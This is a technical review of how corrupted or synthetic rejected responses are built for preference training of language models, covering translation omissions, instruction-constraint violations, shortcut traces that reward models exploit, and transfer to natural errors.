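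In *Reducing Word Omission Errors in Neural Machine Translation*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) made negative examples by deleting words from correct translations. They varied the number, frequency and part of speech of the deleted words. After ordinary training, they trained the model further to give the correct translation a higher probability than the damaged one. They tested translation into English from Chinese, German and Russian, and reported fewer omissions and better translations than three comparison methods. *Issue #52* (2019), a review on the blog of the translation company RWS, adds that the further training took only hundreds of steps and that human evaluators found 1.6 to 3 times fewer omissions.

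Rule-based deletion did less well in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduces CPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term for the chosen response. In one experiment, the researchers damaged each chosen translation by deleting words with a probability of 0.15 and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 0.3. They compared these copies with natural rejected translations, each the lowest-scoring of three good candidates. The table gives scores from two automatic quality measures, averaged over five languages.

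| Training of the 13-billion-parameter model | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Supervised, chosen translations only | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| CPO, damaged copies | 82.18 | 88.23 | 83.13 | 92.80 |
| CPO, natural rejected translations | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

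The damaged copies gave almost no improvement over supervised training on the chosen translations. The differences range from −0.17 to +0.71, below the 1.24 improvement that the researchers estimate is needed for 80% agreement with human judgement. For translation from English, natural rejected translations gave gains of 3.32 and 1.51 over supervised training, both above that threshold.

This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who counted omissions as well as measuring quality. The CPO experiment also mixed deletions with swaps, so it can't isolate the effect of omission. A 20-word sentence lost three words on average, which often makes the damage obvious from the grammar. Deleting whole clauses can also break the grammar. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) uses such deletions to test translation models, and one of its German examples keeps an "even if"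 clause but has no main clause.

Severely damaged text may make a poor rejected response. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) reports that CPO worked best when the rejected translations had about 90% of the base model's quality, and that very poor ones hurt performance. A translation cut in half would probably fall far below that level.

Naturally incomplete translations are an alternative to truncated text. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) collected translations from people, ChatGPT and commercial translation tools. A program measured the share of source words with a counterpart in each translation. The translation with the highest share became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response, provided the shares differed by at least five percentage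 points. After DPO on about 20,000 such pairs, human evaluators found no omission in 80% of 100 difficult Chinese sentences translated into English, up from 56%.

That gain probably overstates the benefit. The researchers picked the sentences where the original model scored worst, so a different model would probably do better on them even without a real improvement. Supervised training on the chosen translations alone was also competitive on the difficult sentences, but did worse than DPO on the easier ones. Over the full test set, one quality measure rose slightly and another fell.

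No published experiment seems to have trained a general language model with DPO using truncated answers as the only rejected responses, then measured how often it leaves out something the prompt asked for. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* uses truncated texts only in combination with other corruptions. An experiment that isolates truncation should compare the four kinds of cut, with and without the end token. It should also include prompts that need only a short answer, because otherwise a model that just writes more would appear to have learned completeness.

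## Answers edited to break an instruction

A complete and true answer can still break an instruction in the prompt, for example by using 80 words when the limit was 50. Many instructions concern the form of the answer, and a short program can check these without judging the content. IFEval, an instruction-following test, has about 540 prompts with 25 types of checkable constraint.

| Constraint | Check | Edit to the answer | Change to the instruction |
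|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Count the words | Add a sentence | Lower the limit |
| Must contain "budget" | Search for the word | Replace it with "money" | Require "schedule" instead |
| Must not contain "cheap" | Search for the word | Insert it | Forbid a word that the answer contains |
| Valid JSON (a format for structured data) | Run a JSON parser | Delete a bracket | Ask for plain text |
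| In Spanish | Run a language detector | Add an English sentence | Ask for French |
| Exactly three items | Count the list markers | Delete an item | Ask for four |

The check used on the original answer can also confirm that the edited one breaks the instruction, just as tests can confirm that mutated code fails. It catches failed edits, such as when a rule replaces the required word "budget" in one sentence but misses it in the next. Some checks are more exact than others. A parser can settle whether a text is valid JSON, but a language detector may misjudge a short answer, and one program may count "twenty-one" as one word and another as two.

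### Editing the answer or the instruction

The last two columns of the table show two ways to make a violating pair. Suppose the prompt is "How can I sleep better? Use at most 20 words."

| Method | Limit in the prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the answer | 20 words | Go to bed at the same time every night, keep the bedroom dark and avoid coffee after lunch. | Go to bed at the same time every night, keep the bedroom dark and avoid coffee after lunch. I hope these tips help you sleep better. |
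| Change the instruction | 12 words | Keep regular hours, darken the bedroom and avoid late coffee. | Go to bed at the same time every night, keep the bedroom dark and avoid coffee after lunch. |

In the first row, the program padded an 18-word answer to 26 words. Both answers are identical up to "lunch", so that text cancels in the DPO loss, which then mostly compares the probability of stopping there with the probability of adding "I hope". A model can get this pair right by never adding a friendly closing line, without counting words or reading the limit.

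The rejected response in the second row is the same 18-word text that was chosen in the first. It is wrong only because it breaks the new limit. The drawback is that someone has to supply another answer that meets that limit.

Tightening limits is not enough, however, because the rejected response would then always be the longer one. The pipeline should also use the same two answers with the 20-word limit, where the longer one can be the chosen response because it gives more specific advice. Call the longer answer A and the shorter one B. If training changes their probabilities without regard to the limit, the margin M for preferring A under the first prompt becomes −M under the second. The combined loss is then

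$$-\log\sigma(\beta M)-\log\sigma(-\beta M)\ \ge\ 2\log 2$$

which is lowest at M = 0, where training starts. The model can lower the loss only by treating the two prompts differently. It still might not learn to count, since a rough habit of writing less when the limit is smaller would also work.

### The Ling format pairs

The Ling team trained on pairs of the first kind, where the prompt stays the same and the form of the answer differs. After ordinary DPO, according to *Every FLOP Counts*, the team noticed that the model had trouble following formatting instructions. It therefore added a round of DPO on the masked format pairs mentioned in connection with truncation, where the reasoning is identical and only the format tokens count towards the loss. In the notation used earlier, the mask replaces Δ(y) with

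$$\Delta_{\text{format}}(y)=\sum_t m_t\,\delta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where m_t is 1 for a format token and 0 for any other.

The mask matters most when the formats differ early. Suppose the prompt asks for numbered steps and the rejected response uses bullets. The responses differ from the first token, so the probabilities of the identical calculations that follow don't cancel. Plain DPO would push down the probability of correct calculations in the rejected response, whereas the masked loss compares only the numbers and bullets. If the responses differ only in how they present the final answer, the probabilities of the shared reasoning before it cancel even without the mask.

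| Test | Supervised training | After DPO | After format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.78 | 65.76 | 67.67 |
| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

All seven scores rose after the format training. The team says the model lost fewer points to formatting errors, so the gains probably come from answers that were already right but that the grader could not read. The largest gain, 6.6 points on GaoKao, may amount to only six questions, since the three GaoKao scores fit a test of 91 questions. The table also has no run without the mask, so we can't tell from it whether masking helped, and none of the tests measures how well the model follows unfamiliar format instructions.

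### Length limits that reverse a preference

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changes the instruction and leaves the answers unedited. The researchers started with 3,200 human-ranked pairs and dropped 223 whose answers differed by fewer than ten words. They made two copies of each remaining pair and added a maximum length to each prompt. In one copy, the limit is ten words above the longer answer's length, so both answers obey it and the original preference is kept. In the other, the limit is chosen at random between the two answers' lengths, so only the shorter answer obeys it and becomes the chosen response.

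People had preferred the longer answer in 1,894 of the pairs and the shorter one in 1,083, so the method reverses 1,894 preferences, though the paper gives the number as 1,083. In the reversed pairs, the same two texts appear with both labels, as in the example about sleep. In the new data as a whole, the shorter answer wins 4,060 of 5,954 times, so a model that always preferred it would be right 68% of the time without reading the limit. The researchers also trained on the original pairs, where the longer answer won more often, and this partly offsets the imbalance.

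They tested the models on 802 general prompts, each with a length limit set by the shortest answer from three strong models. GPT-4 compared each answer with that shortest one, but any answer over the limit lost automatically. The last column in the table divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model and training | Answers over the limit (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate within the limit (%) |
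|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, DPO | 65.8 | 4.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, R-DPO (length penalty) | 45.0 | 7.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, DPO with length instructions | 7.1 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 58.1 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO with length instructions | 6.1 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 7.1 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO with length instructions | 3.1 | 25.6 | 26.4 |

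Nearly all of the improvement in win rate comes from the models learning to obey the limit. The quality of answers within the limit hardly changed, though this comparison is rough because the models stayed within the limit on different prompts.

The researchers also shortened the limits step by step, down to a tenth of their original size. Nearly all of the shortest limits were under 50 words, which was rare in training. The Llama-2-70B model trained on length instructions still exceeded fewer than 10% of them, while the DPO model exceeded almost all. So the skill carried over to unfamiliar numbers. But every prompt stated the limit in the same words, and the researchers didn't test minimum lengths or other kinds of constraint.

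### Corrupted instructions in Suri

Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024), in *Suri*, went further and used the same response on both sides of the comparison. They took 20,000 texts by human writers, each about 2,000 to 5,000 words long, and had GPT-4 write an instruction with around ten constraints that could have produced each text. GPT-4 then minimally edited the constraints so that the text no longer satisfied them. With y for the text, x_w for the correct instruction and x_l for the corrupted one, the preference part of the loss is

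$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y\mid x_w)}{\text{odds}(y\mid x_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

They added this, with a weight of 0.4, to the usual supervised loss. The method is a variant of ORPO.

Since both sides have the same response, only the instruction can contain traces of corruption. If GPT-4's edits made the constraints sound odd, the model could learn to give any text a lower probability after an odd instruction. Pham and colleagues list the influence of such surface features, including the instruction's length, as an open question.

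They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared it with the same model after supervised training only. The new model was much better at recognizing which instruction fits a text. When each instruction had a single constraint, it gave the text a higher probability under the correct instruction 98.4% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the supervised model and 62.5% for the original. But it was not noticeably better at following instructions. Human readers found that its writing satisfied 68% of the constraints, against 67% for the supervised model, though they checked 321 constraints and could have missed a small benefit.

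Most of Suri's constraints concern content and style, which a program can't check, and language models judged them poorly. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges on only 39% of the constraints, and two other models did worse. All the tests used Suri's own data, so none measured performance on unfamiliar types of constraint.

### Relaxed constraints in Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes a simpler way to change the instruction. GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in a prompt, and the answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response for the original. For example, if the original prompt has a 50-word limit and the relaxed prompt has a 150-word limit, a 120-word answer satisfies the relaxed prompt but violates the original. This method produced almost 20,000 pairs.

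An answer to the relaxed prompt may still satisfy the original, for instance if it has only 40 words. GPT-4o was instructed to relax the constraint in a way that would prevent this, but counting the words in the answer would be safer.

The Tulu developers used such checks on another set of pairs, made by adding IFEval's types of constraint to ordinary prompts. Only about 26,000 of more than 66,000 chosen responses satisfied the constraints. Adding the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point, while the relaxed-constraint pairs raised it much more. Making sure the rejected response breaks a constraint may therefore be more useful than making sure the chosen response complies. However, the two sets also had different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

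### Sorting answers with code

More recent methods sample unedited answers and check which instruction each one satisfies. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each instruction into separate constraints, change one, and write a checking function for each. A function had to run and give the right result on at least five of six test cases.

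Suppose the original instruction asks for at least five examples and the changed one asks for three to seven. Answers with three or four examples satisfy only the changed instruction, so they are the rejected responses for the original. Answers with eight or more satisfy only the original, so they are the rejected responses for the changed instruction. Answers with five to seven satisfy both. An answer with nine examples can thus be chosen under the original instruction and rejected under the changed one. Li and colleagues also used incompatible pairs of instructions, which no answer can satisfy together, and pairs where one instruction is a stricter version of the other. Removing the incompatible pairs lowered the IFEval score most.

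Checking each constraint with its own function caused fewer errors than having a language model judge the whole answer. In a test on 108 answers, 81 of which satisfied their instructions, the functions wrongly failed 15 good answers and passed no bad ones, while the language model failed 29 good answers and passed four bad ones. A good answer that fails the functions' check can still be wrongly labeled as rejected.

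The method in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is only a close relative of fixed-rule corruption, because it uses GPT-4o-mini to check the constraints. It addresses answers that satisfy some constraints and break others. When the researchers paired sampled answers in the usual way, the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint in only 63% of pairs. Their method reverses each constraint that the chosen response breaks. If the response has 250 words and the limit was 200, the instruction becomes "at least 200 words", so the response complies. The method is limited because some constraints have no workable opposite.

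They tested Llama-3.1-8B on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to longer conversations and was not the source of their training constraints. The model scored 66.56 before preference training, 66.66 after DPO and 69.18 after training with reversed constraints. KTO, which learns from individually labelled answers, reached 68.83 without reversed constraints, so much of the gain over DPO may not come from reversing them.

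### Constraint types absent from training

A model that has practised 25 types of constraint may learn to read instructions more carefully, or it may learn only those 25. Two newer tests help show which has happened. The Tulu developers wrote IFEval-OOD, which has 52 constraints outside IFEval's list, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Li and colleagues used IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint. Their comparison includes rejection sampling, which pairs answers that pass the checks with answers that fail them, and AutoIF, in which a language model writes both the instructions and the checking code.

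| Model and preference data | IFEval, before → after | Newer constraint types, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, including relaxed constraints | 72.8 → 81.1 | 17.6 → 23.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B, without relaxed constraints | 82.1 → 82.6 | 26.8 → 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rejection sampling | 71.2 → 75.7 | 26.5 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoIF | 71.2 → 74.1 | 26.5 → 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 |
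| Llama-3.1-8B, rejection sampling | 80.6 → 81.5 | 22.5 → 23.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoIF | 80.6 → 84.3 | 22.5 → 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues | 80.6 → 88.0 | 22.5 → 36.4 |

Gains carry over to unfamiliar types of constraint, but a high IFEval score is a poor guide to how much. Li and colleagues trained these models on IFEval prompts and tested them on 108 other IFEval prompts with the same types of constraint. For Qwen, their method beat AutoIF by 16.6 points on IFEval but by only 0.7 on IFBench, or about two of its 294 prompts. The lead on IFBench was also 0.7 points for Llama. Most of the advantage of changing the instructions was therefore confined to the types of constraint used in training.

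The two Tulu models are only weak evidence that relaxed constraints improved performance on unfamiliar types. Only the 8B model trained on them and only that model improved, but those pairs were just 7% of its preference data. The 70B model started from a higher score and trained on about 83,000 pairs that the 8B model didn't have.

Rejection sampling transferred worst, perhaps because different models wrote its chosen and rejected responses. The chosen ones came from DeepSeek v3.1, a much stronger model than the one being trained, which wrote the rejected ones, so the two could be distinguished by style. In the data that Li and colleagues made by changing instructions, DeepSeek wrote both.

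Li and colleagues' method also helped somewhat with constraints that no program can check. On FollowBench, where GPT-4o-mini judges constraints such as style and situation, it raised Qwen's score from 50.9 to 55.4, while rejection sampling lowered it to 46.2.

### What happens to the content

A constraint check doesn't test content, so an answer with the right number of items but wrong facts still passes. With length instructions, the chosen response in every reversed pair is the one people had ranked lower. This ordering is correct if the limit is strict, but it could teach a model to give less weight to quality.

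The researchers checked for this by testing their models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses ordinary prompts without length limits. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Win rate, DPO → with length instructions | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → with length instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 8.6 → 9.9 | 13.1 → 15.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 12.6 → 12.9 | 23.3 → 20.5 |
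| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 → 7.2 | 13.9 → 15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.8 → 22.7 | 26.3 → 26.5 |

The paper concludes that quality didn't suffer, which is a fair summary of the average result. Two results drop by about three points, but with 805 prompts both drops could be due to chance.

Other experiments also found little damage. Adding the relaxed-constraint pairs to an otherwise identical mix lowered Tulu's average score over many tests from 62.27 to 61.99. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 87.49 to 84.31, while training with reversed constraints brought it to 88.10. Human readers of Suri's long texts preferred the coherence of the model trained on corrupted instructions over that of the supervised model 72% of the time, although both models satisfied the same number of constraints.

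These tests mostly measure content and instruction-following separately. Li and colleagues report the largest gain on IFEval but no score for the quality of the answers behind it. People or a strong model could grade the content of answers that pass every check, which would show whether the model met the constraints at the expense of content.

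## How a model can spot the corruption without judging the answer

A program that damages a correct answer often leaves a surface trace, such as a last sentence that stops halfway. The trace separates the rejected response from the chosen one but isn't the quality the pair should teach. A model that relies on such traces has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training pairs and fails elsewhere.

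### When the loss can ignore the prompt

Suppose some score g(y), computed from the response alone, is higher for the chosen response in every pair. DPO could then change the log-probability of each response by k·g(y), plus a normalizing term that cancels within the pair. The margin becomes

$$M = k\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]$$

The loss falls towards zero as k grows, and the prompt x does not appear in the formula. If g is 1 for a text that ends with a full stop and 0 for any other, the model can correctly rank every pair in which the rejected response was cut off mid-sentence, without reading the questions.

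If a model can identify the corrupted response without the prompt, that is a warning sign but not proof of a shortcut. The equation 48/2 = 26 is false whatever the question was. A model can also use the prompt to find a trace of the corruption, such as a swapped-in name that doesn't occur in the article.

The harm depends on which model learns the shortcut. A model that writes answers may learn to avoid a trace of corruption that it never produced anyway. This does no damage by itself, but it widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so the pair stops contributing to training before the model has learned anything useful from it. The shortcut does more harm in a reward model, because the reward model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one that lacks the trace, and another model then trains on its scores.

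### What random digits give away

Replacing digits at random gives a multi-digit number a leading zero with probability 1/10, but correct solutions almost never contain numbers such as 07. The step 48/2 = 24 has two multi-digit numbers, so its corrupted copy has at least one leading zero with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A model that used only leading zeros, and chose at random when there were none, would rank about 60% of such pairs correctly. Leading zeros alone could lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0.56 at best.

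False arithmetic is a much stronger clue. There are 1,000 ways to fill in a sum of the form a + b = c, where each letter is a single digit. Ten of these are true when a is 0, nine when a is 1, and so on down to one when a is 9. That makes 55 true sums, so about 95% of the corrupted copies are visibly false. A model that checks the sum, and guesses when both versions are true, would rank about 97% of the pairs correctly.

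Checking a sum is an arithmetic skill, but it doesn't teach a model which operation a problem needs. A model that only checks arithmetic would accept 48 × 2 = 96 for Natalia's sales in May. During training, the model needs to read the problem only when the corrupted sum happens to be true, as when 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 2 + 6 = 8. Only about 550 of 10,000 pairs of single-digit sums would be like this.

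Other corruptions leave traces too, and each has a related kind of real error that lacks the trace.

| Corruption | Typical trace | Real error without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mutated code | The program reads a variable that nothing has set | Tidy code that solves a different task |
| Swapped name | One person appears under two names | The wrong person, named consistently |
| Added negation | The word "not" | A false statement with no negative word |
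| Shuffled sentences | "She" comes before any woman | Well-ordered paragraphs that contradict each other |
| Truncated text | The last sentence has no ending | A finished answer that skips part of the question |
| Broken length limit | A stock phrase follows the real ending | Useful text that runs over the limit |

### Four tests for shortcuts

| Test | Procedure | Sign of a shortcut | What a good result leaves open |
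|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only baseline | Train a classifier to guess which response was rejected without seeing the prompt | It scores well above 50% | A stronger classifier might find a trace |
| Held-out corruption | Train on some corruption rules and test on another | The gain disappears under the new rule | The rules may share a trace |
| Answer-preserving edit | Make a change of the same form that leaves the answer correct | The model scores the edited answer much lower | The model may still miss real errors |
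| Natural errors | Test on models' own mistakes | The gain on injected errors disappears | Errors in actual use may differ from the test errors |

A response-only baseline can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that the trained model uses it. It also can't distinguish a trace left by the corruption rule from a real error that is visible without the prompt, so it would score about 97% on the single-digit sums just by checking the arithmetic.

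Edits that leave the answer correct are a more direct test. If a model strongly prefers 48 + 24 = 72 to 24 + 48 = 72, it is reacting to the edit, since both equations are correct. A slight preference would be harmless, because one order may be more common.

A test on natural errors is closest to what the training is for, but a poor result could mean either that the model learned a shortcut or that it properly learned to recognize kinds of errors that rarely appear in the test.

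### Captions that give themselves away

Some of the clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from image captions. Models such as CLIP score how well a caption fits an image, so the image serves as the prompt and the caption as the response. To test whether these models understand how the parts of a scene relate, researchers pair a correct caption with a wrong one, often made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words in the correct caption.

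In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave captions corrupted by fixed rules to two text-only models, one that estimated how plausible a statement is and one that checked grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, these models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models. The rules had produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", which a reader can reject without seeing the image.

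The researchers then built a cleaner test by having ChatGPT write fluent wrong captions and removing by hand any that were true of the image. They kept a subset of the rest in which the wrong caption scored higher on plausibility and grammar as often as the correct one did. Both text-only models dropped to about 50%.

They also trained CLIP on rule-made wrong captions and tested it on both kinds. The table shows how often each model chose the correct caption.

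| Wrong captions in training | Rule-made, replaced words | Rule-made, swapped words | Rule-made, negated | Fluent, replaced words | Fluent, swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Replaced words | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| Swapped words | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| Negated | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |

Training on negated captions raised accuracy on them by 38 points, but by only 0.1 points on swapped captions. The model had probably learned to reject any caption with "no" or "not" in it. Testing on a type of corruption left out of training reveals this shortcut.

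The model trained on replaced words would have passed the same test. It gained 21 points on rule-made swaps, which it had never trained on, but only four on fluent swaps. The untrained model found the two sets about equally hard, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Most of the 21 points probably came from something both rules do, such as producing odd or ungrammatical sentences. A held-out corruption is therefore a much better test if it leaves the text fluent. The training still helped on fluent captions, where it improved results by three to five points.

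Even the cleaned captions had traces of the corruption. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained caption-writing models and tested them on SugarCrepe without the images. The best one scored 82.4%, while a CLIP model given the images scored 72.9%. Length was one clue. Some wrong captions have an extra object or attribute, which makes them longer and so less probable as a whole. For these, choosing the caption with the higher total probability under an ordinary language model was right over 90% of the time.

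The grammar model that helped filter the captions scored only 52.7%, but two closely related models scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and a different language model scored 79.5%. The failure of a response-only baseline is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean, especially if the same model helped filter them.

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) applies answer-preserving edits to captions. It reports that when every edited caption in training is wrong, models learn to treat any edit as a change in meaning. Such a model can reject a reworded caption that still describes the image correctly.

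### Correct and incorrect mathematics in different styles

Traces also appear when the two responses come from different writers. The mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, pairs a correct solution by a person with an incorrect one by GPT-4. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that every correct solution puts the final answer in a box, while every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". They swapped the two formats and retested ten leading reward models.

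One model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, but another's rose from 94% to 95%. The average drop was about ten points. A model that judged by the format alone would have fallen from 95% to 5%, so most of them seem to have used the format as one clue among several.

Other differences in style may also be clues. According to the project page of *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, people often skip steps that a machine would write out. The paper (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH, a test with more similar solutions. GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, and the reward model has to rank it above nine incorrect ones by various models. *AceMath* (2024) notes that accuracy on the RewardBench problems exceeds 95%, while most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

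Part of this drop comes from having nine wrong solutions instead of one. A model that wins 95% of single comparisons would beat all nine about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Scores of 30% are far below that, so the style difference probably inflated the older results. Kim and colleagues also found that RewardMATH scores strongly predicted how well a model did after optimization with the reward model, while RewardBench scores had almost no predictive value. *RewardBench 2* (2025) later took both correct and incorrect solutions from models and checked the mathematics examples by hand.

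Style can also lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. In the hardest part of *RM-Bench* (2024), the wrong response has the more attractive style, and most reward models did no better than guessing. One of the best scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Safety training on pairs from several models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how easily a classifier can separate chosen from rejected responses in safety training. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts but took the responses from different sources. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's response the highest harm rating.

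| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response chosen, the model's own rejected | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
| Best and worst of 11 models' responses, picked by a reward model | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses, picked by a reward model | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 |

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, a linear classifier could separate them from the rejected ones with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. When both came from the model itself, the classifier's scores overlapped more and the loss fell slowly. The researchers conclude that the models learned superficial features of style instead of safety from the easily separated pairs.

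This explanation fits the results, but wrong labels could explain much of the gap. Nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was safer than the one it was paired with, and a model with some safety training will sometimes have refused properly and had its refusal labeled as the rejected response. When a reward model picked the pairs, the average attack success rate fell from 54% to 22%, even though the responses still came from 11 different models. The gap between 22% and 14% is a fairer estimate of the harm from mixing sources. All six models show a difference in the same direction, but with 100 requests per model, the individual differences are uncertain.

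Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the trace in pairs that took the chosen response from the original dataset and the rejected one from the model. The attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt, so none of these obvious differences explains the problem. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. If the two sides are too alike, the labels may be inconsistent or the difference in safety too small to learn from.

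Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 58% on five general tests whether the pairs used GPT-4o's responses or its own, so easily separated pairs don't damage all of a model's abilities.

### Sentences with the important words removed

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) corrupts the test data instead of the training data. In its tasks, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In MNLI, a large collection of such tasks, a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This classifier is the equivalent of a response-only baseline. One clue is that people often wrote contradictions with words such as "not" and "never".

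The researchers removed all the nouns from the sentences and measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept. Models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% on MNLI. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%.

The models might have memorized MNLI during training, so the researchers also made new items from texts published after 1 September 2026. They wrote 168 items in the style of MNLI and 148 that avoided its best-known clues. With nouns removed, eight language models kept 50% to 75% of their performance on the first set and 37% to 57% on the second. With only nouns and verbs left, which removes "not" and similar words, they kept 42% to 59% on the first set and 62% to 74% on the second. Clues in the small words can explain this reversal, which memorization can't.

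The same models scored 93% to 98% on the undamaged items without the usual clues. They could therefore do the task properly, even though they also used clues when available. Most items had only one human labeller, and the items without clues were longer, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

### When a model learns the trace and the skill together

A model can still learn the intended quality when the data also contains a trace. For example, a linear model could learn one weight for a response's trace score and another for its quality score, both starting from zero. If the chosen response in every training pair scores 3 higher on the trace and 1 higher on quality, gradient descent raises the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Once the weights reach 15 and 5, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses is 3 × 15 + 1 × 5 = 50.

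| Test pair | Lead of the better response on the trace | Lead on quality | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| Trace removed | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Trace on the better response | −3 | 1 | −40 |

The model still ranks the responses correctly when the trace is missing, but ranks them incorrectly when the trace favors the wrong one. This could explain how a model can do well on items without clues and still prefer an attractive wrong answer. The trace also reduces how much weight the model learns to put on quality during training. Without the trace, the model would have needed a quality weight of 50 to reach the same margin, ten times what it learned here.

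The ratio depends on how strongly the model represents each feature before preference training starts. A pretrained model may already represent correctness well and the trace only weakly. The same data would then mostly strengthen its use of correctness. The reward model that was unaffected by the exchange of answer formats may be an example. *Reward Auditor* (2025) similarly found that reward models were generally robust to altered inputs in mathematics, though some were weaker on the harder problems of RewardBench 2.

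Two earlier results also suggest that models don't always take the shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues' results barely changed when the mutated programs were rewritten to control for length and variable names. XLNet, already a strong language model, got better at choosing story endings after training only on shuffled news.

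## Whether training on injected errors carries over to errors models make

A model may learn a real skill from injected errors, rather than a shortcut, and still gain little if most of its own mistakes are of other kinds. In the most direct test, such skills mostly did not carry over to natural errors, although the test used supervised training in self-correction instead of preference training.

### Teaching models to correct themselves

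Wu and colleagues, whose rules imitate slips in long multiplication, adapted a training method from self-driving cars to written solutions. A driving system trained only on perfect driving can drift to the edge of its lane and be unable to get back, so engineers shift the camera's position during training and teach the system to steer back.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. For the other version, 20% of the solutions had one to four injected errors. Each wrong step was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The loss skipped the wrong steps, so the model learned to react to errors without learning to write them.

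To test the second version, the researchers cut solutions off right after the first error and had the model continue. They counted an error as recognized if the model wrote the sentence about a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that sentence was right. The natural errors came from the version trained only on correct solutions, so they are the mistakes of a closely related model rather than of the tested model itself.

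| Model and task | Injected errors recognized (%) | Natural errors recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

Error recognition and correction both dropped sharply in every combination of model and task except Qwen2.5 on multiplication, and even there the share of errors corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Raising the sampling temperature or giving the correction more weight in the loss made little difference.

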